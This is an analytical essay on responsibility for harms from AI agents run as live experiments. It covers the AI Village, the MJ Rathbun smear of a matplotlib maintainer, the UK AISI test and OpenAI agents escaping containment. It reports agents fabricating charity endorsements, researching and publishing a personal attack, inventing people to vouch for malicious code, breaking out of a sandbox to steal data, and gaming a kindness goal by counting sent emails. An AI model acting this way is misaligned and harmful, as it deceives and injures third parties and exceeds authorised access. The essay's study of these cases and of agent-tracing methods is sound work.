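# Who answers when an AI agent run as a research experiment harms people who never agreed to take part

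## The parties, the harms and the question

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Most people run agents to get something done, such as booking a trip or writing a program, but some run them to see what they will do. Since 2025, researchers, nonprofits, AI companies, a government institute and hobbyists have run such experiments on the live internet. Some of the agents have sent false or unwanted emails, attacked a man's reputation, posed as people or tried to break into computer systems. The people affected had not agreed to take part. The question is who owes them an explanation, a remedy or money: whoever ran the agent, the organisation behind the experiment, the company that trained the model, or the website the agent acted through.

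Much of the debate concerns five cases. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that agents in the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the American nonprofit Sage, sent charities and journalists emails, most of which contained falsehoods. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a software library, describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on his character after he rejected its code. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under invented identities in a Reddit debating forum to measure how persuasive they were, and told the forum only afterwards. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, according to AISI's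 *Incident Report*. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that in the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and stole data from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How an experiment with live access works

On its own, a language model only reads and writes text. It needs a surrounding program to open a file, run a command or remember its last conversation. The documentation of Apache Magpie, a software project, describes the result as a loop in which the model reads what it has so far and picks one action, a tool carries out the action, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the task is done.

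Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one such set-up. Each agent has its own computer, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Usually on a Monday, staff post a goal in a group chat, such as organising an event or competing to sell merchandise. The program then sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, its own notes and its most recent actions. The model chooses from a menu of tools, such as typing text or clicking at given coordinates. A server carries out the choice and takes a screenshot, which is included in the next prompt. About every 40 actions, the model writes down what it will need later and starts a new session with only those notes.

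Nobody approves these actions one by one. When Binksmith wrote, the agents ran for 20 hours a week, and staff typically sent them one to four steering messages in that time, in addition to the opening goal. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reported that the Village had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Sage deliberately limits its involvement because it wants to observe what agents do by themselves. Still, staff can review one kind of action without reviewing the rest. Sage now requires its agents to get staff approval before they contact a stranger, though not before they reply to someone who wrote first.

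### Who controls what

The operator is the person or group that configures an agent, gives it its goal and access, and can stop it. An experimenter is an operator who runs the agent to learn something from it. The host organisation is the university, nonprofit, company or public body whose name and resources the experiment uses; a hobbyist has no host organisation. The model developer trained the model inside the agent and supplies it. A platform is a service the agent acts through, such as GitHub, Reddit or an email provider. A third party is anyone the agent affects who never agreed to take part. Some experiments also have a human relay, a person who approves, posts or passes on what the agent has written.

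| Party | Before the run | During the run | After a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Chooses the model, the goal, the accounts and any limits on contacting people | Can read the agent's actions and stop it, if anyone is watching | Has the fullest record; can correct and apologise |
| Host organisation | Funds the work and sets its rules, including rules on monitoring | Can watch its own network and order a halt | Can investigate, notify people and compensate them |
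| Model developer | Trains and tests the model; sets its filters and conditions of use | Sees requests to its own service, and nothing if the model runs on the operator's machine | Can cut off the customer and retrain the model |
| Platform | Writes the terms of service and decides how easily anyone can open an account | Sees activity on its own site, often without knowing who is behind it | Can remove material, suspend accounts and warn users |
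| Third party | Controls nothing and knows nothing | Sees only the message or code that arrives | Knows the damage, but often not whom to ask |

Nearly every cell in that table can be filled in for the AISI test. The institute had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and worked with AISI to clean up what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. But the project's maintainer, who had none of this information, was the one who refused the malicious code.

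Much of the table is blank for the MJ Rathbun case, which had no host organisation. The operator rotated between models from several companies, so no developer could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh learned this when the operator wrote to him anonymously. Before that, he had no way to find out whose agent it was. He concluded that the person who deploys such an agent is theoretically responsible for it but can't be found in practice.

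### What can go wrong for a stranger

The harms differ in size and in what it would take to repair them. Wasted time is the mildest. The programmer Rob Pike received, and resented, an AI-written thank-you note that Simon Willison, a software developer, traced to the AI Village. One such note takes seconds to delete, but the wasted time adds up for volunteers who must review whatever code agents submit, and it grows with the number of people running experiments.

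Deception does more harm, because the recipient may act on the false claim. A correction can repair the harm if the sender learns that the claim was false and knows who received it. Damage to reputation is harder to undo, because neither side can identify most of the people who read a public attack. Shambaugh wondered whether a future employer's AI tools would find the post about him and treat it as true. Loss of privacy cannot be undone once the information is out, and the agent that wrote the post had also searched the internet for personal details to use against him. Malicious code and intrusion can spread furthest, from one compromised project to everyone who installs it.

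It also matters whether the study needed the harm. The Zurich researchers deceived the forum's members by design, because they could not have measured what they wanted to if the members had known. Sage did not plan for its agents to invent endorsements, nor did AISI plan for its agents to invent people. Experimenters who chose the harm have to argue that the study was worth it, while those who did not choose it can argue that no one could have foreseen it.

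An agent can cause harm that nobody planned even when it was deliberately given internet access. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, that Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and that AISI had opened the connection deliberately. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She objected to talk of agents "going rogue" because, in her view, it risks hiding the human decisions behind an incident.

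Surprise also becomes a weaker excuse as a kind of harm becomes familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he had expected. Because worms were new then, it was arguable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same defence now. Something similar applies within a single project. Once Sage had seen its agents' emails, it could hardly have called a second batch unforeseen. It told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages.

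### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue over these cases often mean different things by "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the senses of the word, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense, and a party has it if it was even a minor cause of the outcome. Under the test Porter and colleagues use, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose an agent emails someone a falsehood. The conditions might be a model that tends to make things up, a goal that requires persuading strangers, a working email account and a lack of checks on outgoing mail. Together they are enough to produce the email, but if any one is missing, the rest are not. The developer, the experimenter and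 the email provider are therefore all causes, so causation alone does little to settle who should answer for the harm.

To be morally responsible, the party must also have had control, meaning it could have acted otherwise, and knowledge, meaning it foresaw the consequences or reasonably could have. Agents make both conditions harder to meet, because many people contribute to what an agent does and each may have controlled and known only a part of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this kind of technology creates a "responsibility gap", because the less people can control a machine, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The argument is weaker for experiments than for most uses of AI, because an experimenter gives up control on purpose and can usually end the run. Porter and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which the human nearest the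 machine takes blame that belongs to people further up. Researchers call that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, put it right and accept sanctions. Porter and colleagues tie it to blame and say that only a party that fell short of some standard deserves to be held accountable. The duty should arguably be wider, because the party with the records is often the only one able to explain what happened, and someone falsely accused needs that explanation whether or not anyone was at fault.

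Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, or to obey a court order, because of a harm. When liability is fault-based, the injured person must show that the defendant did something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions: the act caused the harm; the act was faulty, because it intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely; and the harm was of the sort that the act had made likely. An experimenter who lets an agent email strangers unchecked makes false emails likely. If one of those emails happens to crash an old computer, the third condition probably isn't met.

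Strict liability does not require fault, so having taken care is no defence. Many legal systems apply it to defective products. Under a fault rule, the victim bears the loss if everyone behaved sensibly. That could happen in Britain, where strict liability for products does not cover pure software, as the Law Gazette reported. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed. All these claims generally require actual harm, and AISI found no real-world damage from its agents' attempts, so there is little to sue over.

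The agent can cause harm, but it has no legal personality, so no court can order it to pay. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on the subject in 2025. *AI and the Law* raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" and adds that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. For now, any responsibility beyond causing the harm must fall on people and organisations, or on nobody.

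### One false email

An invented case shows how much the answer can differ among the four senses. A doctoral student employed by a university runs an agent for a project hosted by a nonprofit. The agent's goal is to find users for a free bookkeeping tool. It emails a shop owner, saying that her accountant, whom it names, tried the tool and found that he had been getting her accounts wrong for years. The accountant has never heard of the tool. The shop owner believes the email and switches to another accountant.

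The developer is one cause of the harm, because its model made up the claim, though the developer could not have known that the shop existed. The student is morally responsible, because she had seen made-up endorsements in two test emails and let the agent carry on. The nonprofit is accountable, because its name was on the message and it keeps the records, so it can find out who else received such a claim and write to them. If the accountant sues and wins, the university may have to pay, as the student's employer.

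Suppose the test emails had shown no problems and the student had taken every reasonable precaution. She would be much less to blame, and a negligence claim would probably fail. The nonprofit would still owe the shop owner a correction.

### Three views

One view is that whoever runs the agent answers for what it does. The operator chose the goal, gave the agent access to the accounts and could stop the run. Leaving it unwatched was also a decision. Martin makes a similar point about agents in general: "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans".

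Defenders of open experiments argue that agents are spreading into ordinary life and that a sealed test cannot show how they treat strangers. If somebody has to find out in public, a few unwanted emails may be justified, so long as the experimenter keeps the burden small, publishes what happened and fixes what went wrong. On this view, an experimenter can owe a stranger an apology without having been wrong to run the experiment.

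The third view divides responsibility among evaluators, host organisations and model developers, because each controls something the others do not. An evaluator decides whether to open the network, a host decides whether anyone monitors it, and a developer's training shapes what the model does when a task is very hard. Dividing responsibility this way risks letting each party blame another. But a lone operator cannot retrain a model and may be unable to pay for the damage.

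## The view that whoever runs the agent answers for what it does

A company that hires writers is liable for their errors, and it must honour a contract that its representative signs in its name. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI and Liability* that the same rules should apply when an AI system does the work. They write that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way.

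The main argument for this view is about incentives. AI systems are already cheaper than human writers, lawyers or doctors. If using one also freed a company from blame for mistakes, the company would have a second reason to replace people and little reason to check the output. Air Canada refused to give a customer a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check such text for themselves.

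Experimenters have the same incentive, because an operator who could blame the agent would save the effort of supervising it, and strangers would suffer the consequences. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of agents will stop making commercial sense once companies have to pay for their agents' mistakes. By the same reasoning, an experimenter who cannot put right the harm an agent might do should not run it on the open internet.

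The word "agent" can mislead here because it also has a legal meaning. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the common-law definition, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A language model cannot agree to anything, so Schneier and Sanders are proposing to extend the law to cover AI agents. For experiments, the reason to extend it is that the operator controls the agent's goal, access and supervision.

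Shambaugh wrote in his GitHub reply to MJ Rathbun that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*. He had found a small change that might make the library faster, and he says that describing the change took longer than making it would have. He described it anyway because the project sets aside easy tasks for beginners, who learn to contribute by doing them with a maintainer's help.

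MJ Rathbun submitted the change instead. *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, reports that in the agent's tests the change cut the time for an operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. On Tuesday 10 February 2026 Shambaugh closed the request, because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

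The agent looked into Shambaugh's history and published about 1,100 words on its blog accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then linked to the post under the closed request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February. *Two Hours of War*, dated the same day, describes a "full-on public battle" with him. An apology followed, but the original attack stayed online.

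The agent's attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh called this an example of the system working, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect, but nobody had yet answered for the agent's attack.

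He plotted the account's GitHub activity to find out whether a person had been at the keyboard. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

About a week after the attack, the operator wrote anonymously to Shambaugh, who published much of the statement. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a newly released program for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had told it to schedule almost all of its work itself and to blog often, which let the operator follow along without getting messages.

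The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. (In one sentence of the published statement, the operator claims to have told the agent what to say, but a "not" seems to be missing.) After hearing that the post had been badly received, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

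The statement included the agent's personality file, which an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. This file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against anyone who tried to intimidate the agent, and not "stand down" when the agent was right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" barred the agent from being an asshole or leaking private information, and made everything else "fair game". Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually requires elaborate tricks to get past its training, and he found none here.

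The operator's apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so the agent's internal workings could not be recovered, as Slashdot reported.

### How much the agent did on its own

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

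| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence | What the operator would have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | It was active for 59 hours; the long posts came too fast for a person; it attacked nobody else | Careless set-up and supervision |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and apologised half-heartedly | A deliberate attack, using the agent as a tool |
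| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent had been known to do this before | A deliberate attack and a false identity |

People do pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh could not tell who had written the combative lines in the personality file. Some contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God", while others read like AI writing. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of the lines, the agent added or changed others, and the operator then found the public reaction too interesting to stop the experiment.

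He also thinks the exact explanation matters little, because whichever one is true, personal attacks have become easy to produce, hard to trace and effective. If an agent can produce one by accident, someone can easily get one on purpose. This seems right for the people attacked. It also supports the view that operators answer for their agents, because every explanation in the table leads back to the person who ran the account.

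The explanation matters a great deal for blame, however, because ordering a smear is much worse than failing to notice one. The man who was attacked also estimated the odds himself, based partly on a statement that nobody can check now that the machine is gone.

### The responsibility gap

If the most likely explanation is correct, the operator can appeal to the responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual arrangement, in which a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do and an operator who follows the instructions accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something outside its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

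Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that can adjust how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the robot to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would, so blaming either would be unfair. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

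The MJ Rathbun case fits the argument well. The operator could not have learned from any manual what the agent would write after a rejection. The agent could edit its own personality file, it had been reading Moltbook, and the model behind it kept changing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent's behaviour can come from several sets of instructions at once, along with its tools and other agents, so no single party fully controls it.

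The agent posted a comment disputing that "the operator is responsible", on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. But an operator can also switch the agent off, as this one eventually did.

Philosophers have proposed many ways to close the gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reviews several and concludes that none is generally accepted. Two of the proposals bear directly on experiments.

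### Blaming the earlier choice

A driver who sets off exhausted and falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car, but we still blame her for deciding to drive. In the same way, an operator who could not have predicted a particular post may be to blame for launching the agent with a blog and nobody monitoring its posts.

Matthias leaves room for this in a footnote. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and strands an executive for half an hour. He says the maker could not have predicted the delay but might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

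MJ Rathbun's operator could have run the agent more safely by letting it write code freely but reading its blog posts before they went up. Matthias dismisses human checking as a general solution because some machines are meant for places where no expert is available, such as a rural clinic without a pathologist. But a non-expert can see that a post attacks a named person. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that there may be no traceable link between what an agent does and any one person's decision, but argues that evidence of someone running the agents under negligent policies could still shift the balance of blame.

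This reply works only if the operator could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm when making the earlier choice. In the operator's favour, OpenClaw was new, the personality file was mild compared with what people write to make models misbehave, and Shambaugh himself called the attack the first of its kind. But the operator had an agent with a combative personality blogging about its dealings with strangers, and checked none of its posts. Such an agent was likely to insult someone or publish something false about them eventually. The operator didn't need to foresee that the person would be Shambaugh, or that the agent would dig into his past.

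The case against the operator is weaker if the agent wrote the combative lines itself. The operator's mistake would then be letting the agent rewrite its own personality without tracking the changes. That still looks careless, but it is harder to say that it was likely to lead to an attack on someone.

This uncertainty doesn't apply to the six days that followed. By then the operator knew about the reaction to the post and could have taken it down. The agent kept submitting code to other projects during that time but attacked nobody else. The operator is to blame for letting the original harm continue, and the responsibility gap is no defence because the continuing harm was entirely predictable.

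A more careful operator might have given the agent a mild personality, read its posts and stopped it at the first complaint. If the agent had still hurt someone in a way nobody had reason to expect, the operator's earlier choice could not be blamed, and Matthias would be right that nobody was at fault.

### Answering without being at fault

That careful operator might still owe the injured person an explanation. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that Matthias's argument is only about who deserves blame. They treat the duty to explain separately, and a person can explain what they did even if they couldn't have predicted the result.

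AI can also make explanations harder to give. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she used a system she doesn't understand to reach it. MJ Rathbun's operator likewise wrote that they did not know why the agent had attacked. It would be unfair to demand that explanation, but the operator could say what the agent was for, what instructions it had and what it had done, and could hand over the records.

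By that standard, the operator did part of what they owed. Shambaugh learned much more from the statement and the personality file than he could have found out alone. But both came from someone he could not question in public, and neither gave the reason for the six days. Deleting the machine was worse, because its records might have shown who wrote "Don't stand down". Even an operator blameless for the attack would have had a duty to keep them.

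Matthias also addresses who should make up for the harm. When an accident is nobody's fault, he says, society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. He illustrates this with a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm. The space programme that sent the vehicle bears that loss. Shambaugh had no part in the experiment, and no insurance scheme exists for people in his position. If the operator does not compensate him, he bears the loss himself. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, and he thought himself unusually well prepared, because he already understood how such agents work and had removed his personal information from data brokers' lists.

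It seems fairer for the loss to fall on the person who chose to run the experiment than on a stranger who gained nothing from it. An operator should therefore take down a false post, publish a correction where the post appeared and cover reasonable costs, even if they could not have foreseen the harm. Whether a court would order any of this depends on defamation law and on whether the court would treat an operator like an employer.

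*Agents of Chaos* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that responsibility for agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and asks whether it belongs to the agent's owner, the user who set off the behaviour or the organisation that deployed it. That question is difficult when those are different people. MJ Rathbun's operator appears to have owned the agent, instructed it and deployed it, so there was little doubt about who should answer for it, but nobody could make them answer.

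### Finding the operator

The AI Incident Database lists the party that deployed MJ Rathbun as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He has called for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the legal case for tying each agent's actions to a human. In its hypothetical example, investigators find that a network intruder identified itself as a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. That would not show that Anthropic told it to break in, just as the make of a getaway car does not identify the driver. The paper compares the missing way of tying an agent to a human to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check whom they are dealing with.

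In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a technical method for tracing an agent to the account behind it. In their view, the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is running it. The company has records of every request and the account that sent it, but doesn't know which requests led to the harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, each company had half of the evidence, and the source became clear only when they put their findings together.

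The method traces an agent to the account running it by sending the agent a made-up reference code. Suppose an agent is harassing people by email. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, replies with a message containing the code. When the agent reads the message, it sends the text to the company hosting its model. The authorised body then gives the code and the approximate time to each participating company. Each company searches its records for that period, and the one that finds the code can warn or suspend the account, or disclose its owner if the law requires it.

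If the operator is not trying to hide, this works very well. In tests, the search found every code the team had placed in a conversation or in a web server's responses to a hacking agent. Codes on web pages were less reliable, because some agents use another program to summarise a page first, and the summary can omit the code. Even then, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

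For operators who try to hide, Chocron and colleagues use a less obvious signal. It combines ordinary features of a message, such as its mood and subject, that software can recognise in the records. They tested it on computer-generated conversations, stored web pages and 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. With five features, the search found about 96% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. On web pages it found about 97%, with 10.6% false matches. But when an operator knew which features might be used and tampered with the incoming text, the search found only 19% of the marked conversations.

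The false matches matter because large companies handle so many conversations. If 10,000 were under way during the period searched, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting with nine features would reduce that to about 20, but would miss a fifth of the conversations the search is meant to find. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the results as a list of candidates for people to investigate. They also acknowledge that the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

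The method might well have found the account behind MJ Rathbun. The agent was checking GitHub for replies, so anyone could have posted a code there for it to read. The operator switched between providers, but a search could still have worked, because the company whose model read the code would have had a record of it, and one match is enough. The search would have failed if that company had not taken part or had already deleted its records.

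The method cannot work for a model running on the operator's own computer, because no outside company has records to search. Where it does work, it leads only to an account, so investigators would still have to find the person behind it. No model provider has yet tried the method on its live records. A volunteer like Shambaugh could not have started a search himself, since only an authorised body can ask for one. There is good reason for that restriction, because a tool that let anyone unmask an agent's owner would also help people who wanted to harass them.

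For now, holding operators responsible works best against those who are easiest to find. A university, nonprofit or government institute puts its name on its experiments and has a reputation to lose, while a hobbyist with a rented server can apologise anonymously and delete the evidence. This weakens Schneier and Sanders's argument about incentives, because the threat of having to pay does little to make people careful if they don't expect to be found.

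## The view that open experiments justify small burdens on strangers

Sage is very easy to identify as the operator of its agents. Their emails include the AI Village's name and web address, anyone can replay what the agents did, and staff write publicly about the failures. Critics question whether Sage should have let the agents write to strangers at all, and its defenders have a serious answer.

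### What an open experiment can find

Companies have begun giving work to teams of agents, which most people know only from the sellers' demonstrations. If outsiders can't watch agents attempt real tasks, only the sellers will know how they behave. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, compares it to a field site. Some of the faults she describes take days to develop, so a short test of one agent would miss them. In one, an agent condenses its notes again and again until a conclusion is left without the doubts that went with it, and other agents then build on that conclusion.

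Agents need real accounts to do real tasks, and it is hard to organise an event without writing to people. In spring 2025 four agents raised $1,984 for two health charities, according to AI Digest, the Sage website that keeps the Village's history. Later that year about 25 people came to a park for a live story performance that agents had organised.

Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, called the money a modest return, and it is modest next to the Village's running costs, which Binksmith puts at about $10,000 a month. The experiment therefore has to be justified by what people learn from it, and Sage has released more than a year of transcripts for researchers to study.

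The burden on a stranger is one email, which takes perhaps a minute to read and delete. Human researchers, charities and salespeople also write to people without asking first. Few would say that a student who emails a charity with a question has wronged it. On this view, an agent may do the same as long as somebody learns something worth knowing.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, gave the agents the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. They built a web tool that checks which government benefits a person might qualify for. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) recounts what came next in a summary written by a Claude model, which may contain mistakes. The agents planned to promote the tool on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they switched to email. By the end of that day they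 had contacted more than 50 organisations. The next day they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

In November the goal was to make a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports that the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks across the two campaigns, and that most of the emails contained falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Sage had no rule at the time that would have limited the number of emails.

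Heifer International was the only charity that answered. It turned down two agents, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in separate replies. In its written reasoning, Sonnet took the refusal as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof".

The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet told one charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but another Village agent had run that test. In a different email, Sonnet credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool and that one or two other charities, which it had made up, would soon do the same. Kozobarich reports that by the end, agents were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut its screening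 time by 90%.

Opus's notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet's version of it, yet Opus went on to write in tens of emails that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in any agent's reasoning and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. That matters for understanding the models, but a charity that received the email was misled whether or not the agent meant to deceive it. The mistake also got into the Village's history on AI Digest, where a summary written by Sonnet 4.5 describes Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener", which Tekofsky denies.

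This is useful to know, and it would be better for a charity to discover it than a bank. The comparison between models is less informative. GPT-5 sent seven emails and also made up endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. But in the puzzle campaign most of the Claude agents also began accurately, and started inventing details such as testimonials from teachers only after about five to ten emails. Gemini's seven emails are therefore weak evidence that it would have stayed truthful over fifty.

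### Random acts of kindness

Tekofsky's account came out on 21 November. On 22 December, Binksmith asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. He said an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

The agents put their effort into confirming that each email had been sent. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another summary by Claude, describes how they clicked "send", looked for Gmail's confirmation and checked the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but almost none qualified under Binksmith's rule. The only confirmed warm reply was from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada.

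One of that day's emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the Village's public records. Claude Opus 4.5 had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created well-known programming languages. At 18:37 UTC, the agent reported that it had found Pike's address. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address, even if the programmer has hidden it on the site. The agent typed Pike's address into a new message, and its session ended.

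Two minutes later the agent reported that it had added a subject line. By 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career, and by 18:43 it had pressed "send" and the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. It then began choosing the next recipient. The sequence took about six minutes, and no person took part. In the email, the agent credited Pike with showing that the best solutions come from removing complexity. The email ended with a notice that the sender was an AI system and that conversations with it are public by default.

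Van Rossum replied, "Stop." Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Dan Abramov, another developer, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kindness.

### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison thought Sage was at fault for letting its agents email strangers with no human review. Sage's staff had written about the falsehoods in the autumn emails, but he thought this was the wrong lesson to draw, since agents obviously make mistakes. He wrote that deciding to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". By that standard, the email to Pike was wrong even though it was polite, labelled as AI and apparently accurate.

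It matters who decides to send a thank-you note because writing one takes a person time, which limits how many they send and shows the recipient that they meant it. An agent can send dozens in a day, so its gratitude means very little to the person who gets it. Willison also disliked the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

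Binksmith replied the same day. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not really grappled with the problem. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", but the reaction had been worse than Sage predicted. Sage had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. He explained that the agents had accounts so that Sage could see how well they handled real tasks, such as running a shop. He conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began writing to charities.

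That concession is the weak point in Sage's defence. The autumn campaign had shown that these agents would email anyone who might help them reach a goal. Sage then gave them a goal that involved strangers and rewarded higher numbers, and left them free to use email. The result is therefore hard to call an accident of open-ended research.

Binksmith was probably right about the minutes recipients lost, but lost time doesn't seem to be what angered Pike. His post attacked the AI industry for damaging the planet and society and then sending a machine to thank him. Some people object strongly to AI, and an agent picking names from a list of famous programmers has no reliable way to identify them. Most recipients lose a minute, so the average burden looks small even though a few find themselves part of something they despise.

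### From an instruction to an approval tool

Sage first responded with an instruction in the agents' prompt and a message in their chat. The agents stopped emailing and started preparing contributions to other people's software. Within 40 minutes, Binksmith had to forbid those too, along with comments on GitHub. Willison initially thought Sage should disable the email accounts. He changed his mind when he realised that an agent with a whole computer could open a free account elsewhere, so Sage would have to tell it not to anyway.

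In March 2026, going by the Village's count of days, staff asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* reports that within half an hour the Village's agents had opened more than 20 "issues", public notes attached to a software project. Although the goal was to reach other AI agents, people often run such projects and read the notes.

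The approval tool followed in April. Before an agent contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or did not consider it at all. Replies and messages to other AIs do not need approval.

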